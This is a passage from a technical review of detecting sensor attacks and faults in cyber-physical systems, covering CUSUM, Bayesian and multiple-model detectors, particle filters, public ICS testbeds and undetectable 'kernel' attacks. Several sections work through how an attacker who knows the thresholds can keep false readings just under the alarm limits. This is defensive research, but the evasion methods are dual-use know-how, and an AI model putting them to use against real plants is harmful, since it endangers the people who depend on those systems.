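| Replay | 0.42 s | 4.63 s |

The detector missed no attacks for λ between 0.2 and 0.8, but missed some at higher values. False alarms were very frequent at λ = 0 and fell sharply above it. In a scenario with a five-second deadline, CUSUM detected all six attacks in time. A fixed-window detector was too late because it can respond only when its window ends.

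The results for short deadlines are less clear. Akowuah and Kong state that the detector catches the gradual attack within one second when λ is at most 0.25, but their table lists a detection time of 1.57 seconds at λ = 0.2. The deadline estimate also starts from the current sensor reading, which the attacker may already control. In the lane-keeping car, a biased sensor soon reads close to zero again, so the calculated deadline would be too long just as the car reached the line.

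The absolute residual they used would also work badly with the car's single sensor. The slow drift raises the average absolute residual by only about 2 percent, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative noise from cancelling. The recorded car had many related sensors, which may have kept the network's prediction closer to the truth when one sensor changed. Because the attacks altered recordings, the false readings could not affect how the car drove.

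### Attackers who know the threshold

Akowuah and Kong assume that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. An attacker who knows the filter and the thresholds can choose each false reading to produce a particular residual. In the lane-keeping car, three residuals of 0.6 m followed by residuals of zero move the car 0.9 m to the left, over the line. Each 0.6 m residual is below the 0.62 m limit, and together they raise the CUSUM by only 8.7. If the CUSUM starts near zero, neither test raises an alarm.

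A lower threshold leaves less room for such an attack but causes more false alarms. Some researchers treat this choice as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender sets the threshold first and the attacker then picks the best response.

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, studied a water network in which an attack does more damage when demand is high. The attacker knows the thresholds and chooses the hour to start. The defender pays for damage until detection, for false alarms and for each change of threshold. With a cost of 8 for a false alarm and 10 for a change, the best fixed and time-varying thresholds compare as follows:

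| | Fixed threshold | Time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay for the chosen threshold | 6 hours | 23 hours early in the day, then 1 to 3 hours |
| Start of the most harmful attack | Hour 9 | Hour 13 |
| Damage before detection | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
| Defender's total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

The time-varying threshold cut the total loss by 24 percent. It cost slightly more to run, but it made the detector sensitive during the hours of high demand, which reduced the worst damage by about 60 percent. The advantage disappeared when each threshold change cost 45 or more. The calculation uses one day's demand curve and assumes that the detection delay depends only on the threshold. An attacker who shapes the signal to stay below the threshold could make the delay much longer.

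In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) simulated a chemical plant and trained models to predict each critical sensor's reading from the other sensors. The attacker could alter a limited number of sensors, provided that every residual (the difference between the predicted and measured readings) stayed within its threshold. An attack on the plant's sensors could drive the reactor above its safe pressure of 3,000 kPa within two hours.

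Their defence lowers the alarm threshold for sensors where a hidden attack does the most harm and raises it for those where an attack does the least, which keeps the total number of false alarms about the same. They report that this significantly reduced the impact of hidden attacks, but show the size of the reduction only in a graph. In the same experiments, neural networks predicted sensor readings more accurately than linear models but were often more vulnerable to hidden attacks.

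These games also assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) relaxes this assumption by giving the defender only probabilities for the attacker's possible aims. The defender switches between thresholds to limit the damage.

### Readings that do not arrive

A lost reading has no residual, so the detector has to test the timing of messages instead. The lane-keeping car expects a reading every 0.1 seconds. Suppose its link normally loses 1 percent of readings, each independently. If the detector raised an alarm at every loss, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it waited for two losses in a row, it would raise a false alarm only about once in 10,100 steps, or every 17 minutes, and would still detect a completely blocked link within 0.2 seconds.

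An attacker who blocks only some of the readings may avoid long gaps but still raises the loss rate. Normally, an average of one reading in 100 is lost, and the chance of losing six or more in 100 is about 0.05 percent. If the attacker raises the loss rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to about 94 percent.

CUSUM can test this rate without waiting for a full window. To detect a rise from 1 to 10 percent, the detector adds ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30 for each loss and ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.095 for each arrival, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. A threshold of ln 500 = 6.2 guarantees at least 500 steps between false alarms on average. Three losses close together are enough to exceed it. At a 10 percent loss rate, detection takes roughly 40 to 50 readings.

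The same method works for arrival times. The detector subtracts the normal interval from each measured one, divides the difference by the usual variation and adds up the results. It can catch a link that gradually slows down, or extra messages that someone inserts between the real ones. The clock has to be trustworthy, and the test needs a separate model for busy periods, when delays normally increase.

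Lost readings also affect the residual tests. While no readings arrive, the variance of the filter's prediction grows by 0.01 m² a step. After ten losses, the next residual has a standard deviation of 0.37 m instead of 0.2 m. If the detector keeps its old limit of 0.62 m, it has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when the link recovers. The detector should therefore recalculate the limit after a gap.

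An attacker can still avoid an alarm by keeping losses within the link's normal range. Loss tests limit how many readings the attacker can block this way, but they do not show who caused the losses.

### Results on public testbeds

Three public datasets dominate evaluations on industrial plants. SWaT comes from a water-treatment testbed, WADI from a connected water-distribution testbed, and HAI from real equipment combined with simulated power generation. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives their sizes.

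| Dataset | Measured variables | Normal training data | Share of test readings labelled anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 12.1% |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 5.8% |
| HAI | 86 | About 10 days | 4.0% |

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested the residuals of five existing detectors on all three datasets, using a version of HAI with 79 variables. They scored each residual as half the squared distance used in the chi-squared test, and set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of the normal training residuals exceeded it. On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged 78 to 80 percent of the normal test readings. The fifth, GeCo, which derives its rules from the plant's normal behaviour, flagged 1.3 percent.

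The threshold failed because the residuals of normal operation had changed between training and testing. A change over time in the data a model relies on is called *concept drift*. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers on detectors that adapt to such changes. Most of these papers addressed fast data processing or model updates, but few addressed both.

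Updating the definition of normal can also hide an attack. SWaT includes an attack that lasts ten hours, long enough for a detector that learns from the last 12 hours to start treating it as normal. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of updating with AUC, the chance that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUC was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with updates everywhere. It rose to 0.809 when they updated only where scores had been high for most of the test recording. A working plant could not have chosen where to update in advance this way, because the choice depended on the whole recording. The rule also worked poorly on a set of short chemical batches.

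A detector that ranks attacks well may still have a poor threshold. On HAI, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same residuals, with thresholds meant to flag 0.5 percent of normal readings. The chi-squared score caught 72 percent of the attack readings but flagged 2.2 percent of the normal ones. The detector's usual score flagged only 0.51 percent of the normal readings but caught just 38 percent of the attack readings.

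Many published scores look much better, partly because of how researchers count detections. Under *point adjustment*, a detector that flags any one reading in an attack gets credit for the entire attack. *DARTs* (2025) reports all its results this way, including those on SWaT and WADI. In a ten-hour attack with one reading a second, a detector that flags one reading in 500 at random would almost certainly get full credit. So would a detector whose first alarm came in the last minute, when a real plant might already be damaged. Shi and colleagues did not use point adjustment, citing earlier work that found it can inflate scores and distort comparisons.

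*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the ranking of detectors changed with the metric, the treatment of settings and the test procedure. It also warns of *temporal leakage*, in which information from later data enters the training set and makes a detector appear to perform better than it would in use.

The labels in these datasets mark attacks but not ordinary faults. If a sensor wore out during a test and a detector correctly flagged it, the evaluation would count that as a false alarm.

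## What can a Bayesian detector catch?

A CUSUM or chi-squared alarm shows that the residuals are no longer normal, but not whether drift, a frozen sensor or a false signal best explains them. A *Bayesian detector* compares these explanations. It assumes that each sensor has a *hidden condition*, such as normal, drifting, frozen or manipulated, and updates the probability of each condition with every reading.

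### Bayes' rule in odds form

For two conditions, the update is a multiplication:

odds of drift after the reading = odds before × P(reading | drifting) / P(reading | normal)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the reading is from a drifting sensor than from a normal one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each reading adds or subtracts log evidence.

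In the lane-keeping example, a drift of 0.02 m a step shifts the average residual by 0.2 standard deviations. If z is the residual in standard deviations, each reading adds 0.2z − 0.02 to the log odds of drift. When the sensor is drifting, z averages 0.2, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.02 a step. If the odds of drift start at 1 to 1,000, the log odds must rise by ln 1,000 = 6.9 to reach even odds, which takes about 345 steps. By then the bias is 6.9 m, and the car left its lane half a minute earlier.

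CUSUM needed only about 84 steps to detect the same drift. It adds up the same evidence on a different scale, and its threshold of 11.9 corresponds to just 2.4 units, so it raises a false alarm every 50 seconds.

A sudden 1 m jump is far easier to detect. It shifts the first residual by five standard deviations, so that reading adds 5z − 12.5 units, or 12.5 on average. The average gain turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 270 to 1. The actual gain varies with noise, and the chance of reaching at least even odds at the first reading is about 87 percent.

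These figures assume that the detector is set for the true size of the shift. If it is set for a shift of 0.2 but the real shift is s, it gains an average of 0.2s − 0.02 units of evidence a step, which is zero when the sensor drifts at half the expected speed. If the sensor drifts even more slowly, the calculated probability that it is normal rises while its error grows. The designer can include ten possible drift speeds, but if the same starting odds are split evenly among them, detection takes about 115 steps longer.

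The starting odds, or *prior*, matter too. Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 double the wait to about 690 steps. Odds of 1 to 10 cut it to 115, but a healthy sensor then has up to a 10 percent chance of reaching even odds at some point, compared with 0.1 percent for odds of 1 to 1,000. If a condition's prior is zero, no evidence can raise its probability.

### Conditions that change over time

The calculation above also assumes that the sensor has either drifted from the start or will never drift. While the sensor is healthy, each step lowers the log-odds of drift by 0.02 on average. If the sensor began to drift after 1,000 normal steps, the detector would need about 1,345 more steps to reach even odds.

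A *hidden Markov model* avoids this problem by letting the condition change. The designer specifies the probability of moving from each condition to each other one in a single step. The detector then repeats three operations:

1. It uses these probabilities to predict the condition at the next step.
2. It multiplies each condition's predicted probability by the probability of the new reading under that condition.
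3. It divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

If a healthy sensor starts to drift once an hour on average, the predicted odds of drift never fall below 1 to 36,000. The detector then needs at most about 530 steps on average to reach even odds, however long the sensor worked normally beforehand.

This procedure is usually called the *forward algorithm*. *Strategy Phasing of Cyber Attacks on Digital Substations* (2026) uses it to estimate the current and next phases of an attack on an electricity substation. The Viterbi algorithm reconstructs the most likely sequence of phases once the attack has ended.

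Suppose the car's sensor reports to the nearest centimetre. A frozen sensor repeats its last value, and a manipulated one is equally likely to report any value within 2 m of the prediction. The table shows one update after a residual of 1 m.

| Condition | Predicted probability | Probability of this reading | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.7% | 0.00000007 | 2.9% |
| Drifting | 0.1% | 0.0000002 | 0.01% |
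| Frozen | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Manipulated | 0.1% | 0.0025 | 97.1% |

A loose sensor mounting could cause the same jump, so the result is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. The detector gave almost all the probability to manipulation because it had no condition for an accidental jump. If the designer added one with the same prior and the same range of readings, the two conditions would be equally likely. In *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a review of more than 200 papers, Abshari and Sridhar (2025) argue that separating attacks from faults is often impractical during live monitoring. Merging the two conditions into one called "disturbed" would at least avoid a false diagnosis.

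The model for manipulation also makes any residual below about 0.41 m more probable from a normal sensor than from a manipulated one. An attacker who keeps the residuals below that value therefore lowers the detector's estimated probability of manipulation with every false reading.

The frozen condition works well because its prediction is specific. A healthy sensor has only about a 2 percent chance of repeating a reading of zero to the nearest centimetre, so each repeat multiplies the odds of a freeze by about 50. Two or three repeats are enough, whereas the variance test can take up to 11 steps. The detector also catches a steady false reading of 0.6 m this way, before the car reaches the line, but identifies it as a frozen sensor. The attacker could avoid this by varying the last digit.

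### A bank of filters

The residuals so far came from a Kalman filter that assumes the sensor is working normally. A *multiple-model detector* runs a separate filter for each condition. The filter whose predictions best match the readings gains probability.

*Switching and Data Injection Attacks on Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a version in which each filter also estimates the size of the false signal, so the designer doesn't have to know it in advance. The detector updates each filter's probability with Bayes' rule and uses the most probable filter's estimate of the plant's state. It also keeps every probability above a small minimum so it can respond if the attacker changes strategy.

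The paper cites a proof that the probability of the true model tends to 1 over time, in the sense of a geometric mean. The proof requires the true model to be in the bank and the plant to be *strongly detectable*, meaning that if every reading is zero, the state must tend to zero whatever the false signal is. The lane-keeping car fails the second condition because it can stay 1 m left of centre while a constant sensor error of 1 m keeps every reading at zero. No filter can therefore recover its position from that sensor alone.

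Extra sensors make such a detector much more useful. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested one on Khepera, a small wheeled robot with three sensors. Their detector predicts the robot's movement from its commands and compares several hypotheses about which sensors are clean. It can identify the clean sensor even when the other two give the same false position, which defeats majority voting, because the clean sensor's readings fit the predicted movement.

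In 20 experiments, false alarms and misses both averaged below 1 percent, and the average detection delay was at most 0.40 seconds for each attack. The attacks included signal interference, spoofing, malicious software and physical damage. These results depend on at least one sensor staying uncorrupted. Guo and colleagues argue that corrupting all three sensors at once would be very difficult, because each is isolated from the others.

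In *Joint Attack Detection and Secure State Estimation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), Forti, Battistelli and colleagues treat the presence of an attack as a hidden variable that can switch on and off. Their filter calculates the joint probability of an attack and each possible plant state. It also allows for fake messages that replace or accompany real ones. They tested it on a standard power-network model.

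Short attacks can still escape detection. *Active Attack Detection and Control in Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a bank of filters that needs a fixed number of steps to identify the current condition. An attack that is much shorter than this period or begins partway through it may not be detected until the end of the next period, or at all.

### Particle filters for nonlinear plants

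Kalman filters assume a linear plant and normally distributed noise. A skidding car or a road filling with traffic does not behave linearly, and the probabilities may have no simple formula.

A *particle filter* replaces the formula with many guesses, called particles. Each particle holds a possible plant state and can also hold a possible sensor condition, such as "frozen". The filter moves every particle forward with the plant model and some random noise, then weights it by how well it fits the new reading. The total weight of the particles marked "frozen" is the probability of a freeze. The filter then copies the heavy particles and discards most of the light ones.

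A particle filter can miss rare conditions. If a freeze has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the filter draws 1,000 particles, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them represents a freeze. *Particle Filter-Based Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) cites work on a related problem, in which a fault leaves too little variety among the particles. It also cites uses of particle filters to diagnose faults in a mobile robot, an underwater robot and a satellite.

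In *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults*, Wright and Horowitz (2016) dealt with missing hypotheses by modelling only normal sensors. Their filter used 1,000 particles to estimate traffic density on a simulated freeway. Its data came from 41 detectors in the road and speed reports from 2 percent of vehicles. About 30 percent of the speed reports were faulty. The filter rejected any report whose probability density under normal operation fell below a limit α.

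| α | Faulty reports rejected | Valid reports rejected | Reports labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54% | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 2.1% | 11.5% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 62% | 43.6% |

At the best setting, the average error in estimated traffic density was 3.51 percent, compared with 3.43 percent when no reports were faulty. The filter still accepted a third of the faulty reports. Wright and Horowitz describe α as the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a valid report, but at α = 0.1 the filter rejected 62 percent of valid reports. This happened because the test compares α with the height of a probability curve, which is not a false-alarm rate.

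They also gave the filter a wrong prior, setting the chance that a report was valid at 30 percent instead of 70 percent, and concluded that the test tolerates such errors. However, this prior was the same for every traffic state, so it cancels out of their formula and has no effect on the test. They suggest that the method should also work on falsified readings, but did not test this.

### Combining alarms in a Bayesian network

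A system may already have several detectors whose alarms point to different parts of the plant. A *Bayesian network* links hidden causes to the alarms they tend to produce, then calculates which causes best explain the alarms.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but it may be weak. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a biased reading raises no alarm in a drone surveillance system. In the lane-keeping car, a bias that shifts the residual by 0.3 m has a 94 percent chance of passing the single-residual test. A healthy reading passes 99.8 percent of the time, so one reading without an alarm lowers the odds of that bias by only about 5 percent. The drone system has an advantage over the car because it bases its predictions only on trusted sensors.

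In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) use a Bayesian network to decide which sensors to switch off. They test it on a simulated cart that balances a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and velocity, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's angular velocity. A graph connects each sensor to the parts of the state estimate that depend on it. For example, the position estimate depends on both the encoder and the camera, so a false reading from either corrupts it.

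An existing CUSUM detector raises a separate alarm for each part of the estimate. To see how the network combines these alarms, take a simplified graph in which:

- position depends on the encoder and the camera
- velocity depends on the encoder and the inertial sensor
- angle depends only on the camera
- angular velocity depends only on the inertial sensor

Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent prior chance of being compromised, and the detector has a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 30 percent miss rate. If only the position and velocity alarms sound, the probability that the encoder is compromised rises to 65 percent. For the camera it rises to only 1.7 percent, because a false camera reading would probably have set off the angle alarm as well.

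Andersson and Dán also account for an alarm's tendency to stay on once it has started. Without this correction, the network would count a continuing alarm as new evidence at every step. They measure false-alarm rates on normal data. Miss rates are harder to measure, so the method allows a probability distribution over their possible values, although the experiment used 30 percent. Once the network identifies a compromised sensor, the system switches it off and recalculates recent estimates from the other sensors' stored readings.

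When the alarms leave doubt about a sensor, the system can also send a *probing command*. It estimates the state once with the suspect sensor and once without it. It then chooses the command for which the two estimates predict the most different readings, while keeping the cart within safe limits under both. Unlike a watermark, which is random, this command is designed to resolve the doubt about that sensor.

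Probing works only if a command's effect depends on the state. The same push affects a tilted pole differently from an upright one, so the two estimates lead to different predictions. In the lane-keeping car, a command moves both predicted positions by the same distance, so probing would not help.

Probing also disturbs the plant, so the system has to decide when probing is worthwhile. Andersson and Dán analyse a simpler problem, a choice between an inaccurate test with a small penalty and an accurate one with a larger penalty. If the accurate test's immediate benefit ever outweighs its extra penalty, it does so over a single range of intermediate probabilities, and the best long-term policy always uses the accurate test there. With thresholds tuned against simulated random attacks, their system probed when a sensor's probability of attack was between 0.50 and 0.59. A second version, tuned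 on normal data, never probed.

Each simulation lasted ten seconds and failed if the pole fell. The attacks added constant offsets to the sensor readings, such as 0.5 to the encoder's position and velocity.

| Attack | Encoder | Inertial sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | Several durations, including 0.5 s | – | – |
| Two sensors | 3 to 6 s | 4 to 7 s | – |
| Three sensors in turn | 3 to 4 s | 4 to 6 s | 6 to 7 s |

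They compared both versions with five baselines over 50 runs of each attack. One baseline had no defence, and three gave suspicious readings less weight. The fifth ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions, using outside information to know when the attack had ended. No method failed when there was no attack, and some baselines survived the half-second encoder attack. In the longer attacks, every baseline failed in every run.

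Both versions of the new method failed significantly less often, although Andersson and Dán show the exact rates only in a chart. The probing version did better, mainly when the attack involved several sensors. In the two-sensor attack, for example, the version without probing kept giving the encoder a high probability of attack after its false readings had stopped, and the probing version corrected this sooner.

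Andersson and Dán tuned three of the baselines separately for each attack, which favoured those baselines. However, the offsets were constant, and the attacker did not try to avoid the alarms. A drift too slow for CUSUM to detect would give the network little evidence. The network's "attack" condition also includes accidental offsets.

### How uncertain is a neural network?

An ordinary perception network outputs one answer, which may be wrong without any warning. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. It predicts with several sets of weights and averages the results. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that ensembles are mathematically a type of Bayesian neural network whose prior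 comes from the data.

The total uncertainty has two parts:

total uncertainty = data uncertainty + model uncertainty

Suppose ten networks estimate the chance that an obstacle is ahead. If all ten give 50 percent, the image is unclear, and the uncertainty comes from the data. If five give 0 percent and five give 100 percent, the average is again 50 percent, but the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Such disagreement often occurs with images unlike the training data. If all ten give 99 percent, both kinds of uncertainty are small, even if there is no obstacle.

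These measures can miss ordinary noise. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) trained networks with five approximate Bayesian methods and gave them the noise level of each input. The networks' confidence still did not fully reflect the noise, although ensembles responded more than most.

Early research suggested that Bayesian networks could detect manipulated images. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that these networks were uncertain about manipulated images, much as they were about images with random noise. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites evidence that Bayesian networks resist manipulation better than ordinary ones.

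In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the code behind several such claims and found errors that had weakened the test attacks. Earlier work had reported 97 percent accuracy under attack for one type of Bayesian network on images of handwritten digits. With the errors corrected, accuracy fell to 2.2 percent. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory behind these claims, which concerns an idealised case with unlimited data.

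They then tested whether uncertainty could flag the manipulated images. They mixed equal numbers of normal and manipulated digits, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images as more were rejected. A perfect detector would score about 87.5 percent and random rejection about 50 percent. Under the strongest attack, three Bayesian methods scored between 18 and 27 percent, because the networks were more certain about the manipulated images than about the normal ones. The most exact method scored 60 percent on digits but only 41 percent on images of clothing, and it is too slow for large networks.

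Random noise of similar size had almost no effect, with scores of about 99 percent or higher on the digits. However, the simulated attacker had full access to the networks, which many real attackers would not have.

An attacker can also target the model's uncertainty directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that push a model's whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker has chosen. In its simplest example, linear regression, the variance of the prediction is xᵀVx + σ², where x is the input, V measures the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights, and σ² is the noise. An attacker who changes x to make the first term smaller makes the model look more certain, whether or not its prediction is correct. An attacker who replays a normal camera image doesn't need to change it this way, because it already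 produces normal uncertainty.

### Coverage and computing cost

For the lane-keeping car, the results depend heavily on which conditions the designer includes. The figures below use starting odds of about 1 to 1,000.

| Disturbance | When does its condition reach even odds? | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: sudden 1 m bias | Usually at the first reading | A condition for jumps of about this size |
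| Sensor fault: slow drift | After about 345 steps, too late | The right drift speed |
| Sensor fault: frozen | After two or three repeated readings | A condition for exact repeats |
| Spoofing | As for a bias or drift of the same shape | The same conditions |
| Replay | Never, or after about four readings with the right condition | A stored record of past readings |
| Data drop | After two missing readings | A condition for a failed link |
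| Stealthy injection | Never, if the residuals look normal | No condition helps with this sensor alone |

The replay figure is for a detector that compares new readings with the past hour's 36,000 readings, and an attacker who copies the past readings exactly. Small random changes to the copies would defeat this comparison.

For one sensor, a hidden Markov model with four conditions needs only about 16 multiplications a step for its prediction. For ten sensors with four possible conditions each, a complete bank would need 4¹⁰ filters, or about a million. If the designer assumes that at most two sensors are disturbed at once, 436 filters are enough, but the bank then has no correct hypothesis for an attack on three. Wright and Horowitz avoided this growth by testing each sensor separately, but their method still runs the plant model 1,000 times at every step, once for each particle.

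Bayesian neural networks multiply the computation needed to process each image. In the benchmarks of *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library for estimating uncertainty, a deep ensemble needed about four times as much computation as a single network, and one type of Bayesian network needed 16 times as much. A compact ensemble, which packs several small networks into one, needed almost no extra computation.

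## Which attacks can stay hidden from every detector, and what exposes them?

A detector can use only the commands and the readings. If a healthy system could have produced the same commands and readings as the system under attack, no choice of samples, statistics or hypotheses will expose the attack.

Researchers can mean three different things when they call an attack "stealthy". Some attacks are hidden only from a particular detector. In the lane-keeping car, a steady false reading of 0.6 m never triggers the sample-based detector, but CUSUM catches it in less than a second. Other attacks are hidden from every detector that uses the same data. If the position sensor already reads 1 m too far to the right when the car's computer starts, the readings match those of a healthy car that starts 1 m further to the right. A third kind of attack leaves a trace too faint to separate from the noise,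 as when a sensor error grows by 0.02 m a step.

A better detector is enough to catch the 0.6 m reading, but exposing the 1 m error requires different data, such as readings from another sensor.

### Readings that satisfy the plant's own equations

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when a linear plant allows an attack that no detector can find. Let y(x₀, a) be the readings that follow from a starting state x₀ under an attack a. The attack is undetectable if

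y(x₁, a) = y(x₂, 0)

for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂. The readings then have a complete explanation that involves no attack.

For a linear plant, this becomes a test on the matrices. An undetectable attack exists if some number s, attack size g and nonzero state x satisfy

(sI − A)x = Bₐg and Cx + Dₐg = 0

where Bₐ describes how the attack enters the plant and Dₐ how it enters the readings. For a bias in the car's position sensor, A = C = Dₐ = 1 and Bₐ = 0. One solution is s = 1, x = −1 and g = 1, which describes a car 1 m left of centre whose sensor reads 1 m too far to the right. The reading is zero, and s = 1 means that the situation stays the same from step to step. In a plant with a solution for s above 1, the hidden error would grow.

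Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, use the name *kernel attack* for attacks of this type. They show that every linear residual is a filtered version of

r = M̂y − N̂u

where u stands for the commands the controller sent, y for the readings it received, and M̂ and N̂ for filters derived from the plant model. The *kernel* is the set of all pairs of u and y that make r zero, which are the pairs the plant could produce without noise. For the car, the condition is simply yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + uₖ. In a kernel attack, the commands sent and the readings received satisfy the plant's equations, whatever the real plant is doing.

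Several well-known attacks meet this condition:

- A *zero-dynamics attack* adds a signal aᵤ to the commands whose effect never reaches the sensors, so N̂aᵤ = 0.
- A covert attack also changes the readings by a signal a_y that cancels the effect of the altered commands, so M̂a_y + N̂aᵤ = 0.
- A replay attack meets the condition only approximately. The old readings fitted the old commands, and they nearly fit the new ones if the plant is holding steady.

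The lane-keeping car has no zero-dynamics attack on its steering, because any sideways movement changes the reading. But a constant sensor bias satisfies the car's equation, since adding 1 m to both yₖ and yₖ₊₁ leaves their difference unchanged. A loose sensor mounting on this car also has the kernel property after the initial jump, although Xue and colleagues regard that property as a critical distinction between attacks and faults.

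Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the plant's equations and its full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Their results therefore describe the worst case, since few real attackers could know or compute that much. They demonstrate two undetectable attacks on standard network models, one that steals water from a reservoir and another that destabilizes a small power grid.

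They also show that a detector that checks only whether the readings agree with each other at one instant cannot detect any attack on the plant itself. A detector that uses a plant model to follow the readings over time is much harder to deceive, because the false signal has to fit the plant's equations at every moment.

### Attacks within the noise

Noise makes attacks easier to hide. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, and that some other attacks are hidden only because they resemble the noise.

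For the lane-keeping car, we can calculate how well any detector could possibly do. Suppose a detector knows exactly when a bias would start and how it would grow, and only has to decide whether it is there. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no test can then do better than the likelihood ratio. If the bias shifts the average residual by mₖ at step k, the result depends on a single number:

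d = √(Σmₖ²) / 0.2

The table gives the best possible chance of detecting a bias that grows steadily to 1 m.

| Time the bias takes to reach 1 m | Detection with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm | Detection with a 10% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 seconds | 7% | 55% |
| 10 seconds | 3% | 39% |
| 1 minute | 0.7% | 19% |

The false-alarm probability here is for the whole period, not for each reading. When the bias takes twice as long to build up, d² roughly halves, because the residuals are half as large and there are twice as many of them. A real detector would perform worse than the table shows, since it is not given the time the bias starts or how fast it grows. The same limits apply to detecting an ageing sensor.

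Khazraei's (2023) dissertation, *Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studies this kind of stealth in nonlinear plants and in systems that rely on learned perception. It defines stealth independently of any particular detector and reports that a large class of systems is vulnerable even under this strict definition. For linear plants with a Kalman filter, it cites earlier work in which the most severe hidden attacks are possible only if the plant is unstable (small deviations grow by themselves) and the attacker controls suitable sensors.

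Khazraei also simulated attacks on drones that use a camera to land or to follow a ground vehicle. The attacks changed the landing-marker images and the other sensor data together, so that the two stayed consistent over time. Here, "stealthy" meant only that the drone's own detector did not catch the attacks.

### How many sensors are enough?

A second position sensor would expose the slow drift. The difference between two healthy sensors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and feedback does not remove a disagreement between them. If a detector averages the last ten differences, an alarm threshold of about 0.2 m gives a false-alarm rate of one in 500. A drift of 0.02 m a step in one sensor then triggers the alarm after about 1.4 seconds, when the bias is about 0.3 m and the car is still in its lane. Even an error that grows more slowly cannot become large without making the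 sensors disagree.

Comparing two equivalent sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. With three, the sensor that disagrees with the other two is the corrupted one, provided that only one is corrupted. An attacker who controls two of the three can make the correct sensor look corrupted.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general rule for linear plants whose sensors may measure different things. Without noise, an estimator can recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if uncorrupted readings over the observation period would still determine the state after any 2q sensors were removed. This property is called *2q-sparse observability*.

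The number is 2q because two different states could both fit the readings, each if some group of q sensors is corrupted. The two groups contain at most 2q sensors in total, and all the other sensors must fit both states. If those other sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Detecting that something is wrong, without locating it, only requires that the state be recoverable after any q sensors are removed.

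Counting sensors is not enough when they measure different things. Suppose the car has three sensors, two for position and one for sideways speed. If both position sensors are removed, the speed alone does not determine where the car is. Corrupting just one position sensor is therefore enough to leave the car's position uncertain.

The 2q rule covers the worst case, in which the false readings fit both the commands and a possible starting position. In the robot tests by Guo and colleagues, the false readings did not fit both, so one clean sensor out of three was enough.

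Fawzi and colleagues place no limit on the size of the false readings, but they assume that the set of corrupted sensors stays the same. They report that if any controller can stabilize the plant despite such attacks, an estimator can recover its state despite them, so a better controller cannot make up for having too few sensors. Even with enough sensors, finding the corrupted ones can take a lot of computation. If five of 20 sensors may be corrupted, there are 15,504 possible groups of five. Checking a separate residual for each group is impractical, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method.

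### A safety monitor with corrupted readings

In *runtime assurance*, an unverified learned controller runs the plant until a monitor finds that safety is at risk and hands control to a verified fallback. The monitor also depends on readings, which an attacker may have corrupted. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines when the monitor can still work despite corrupted readings.

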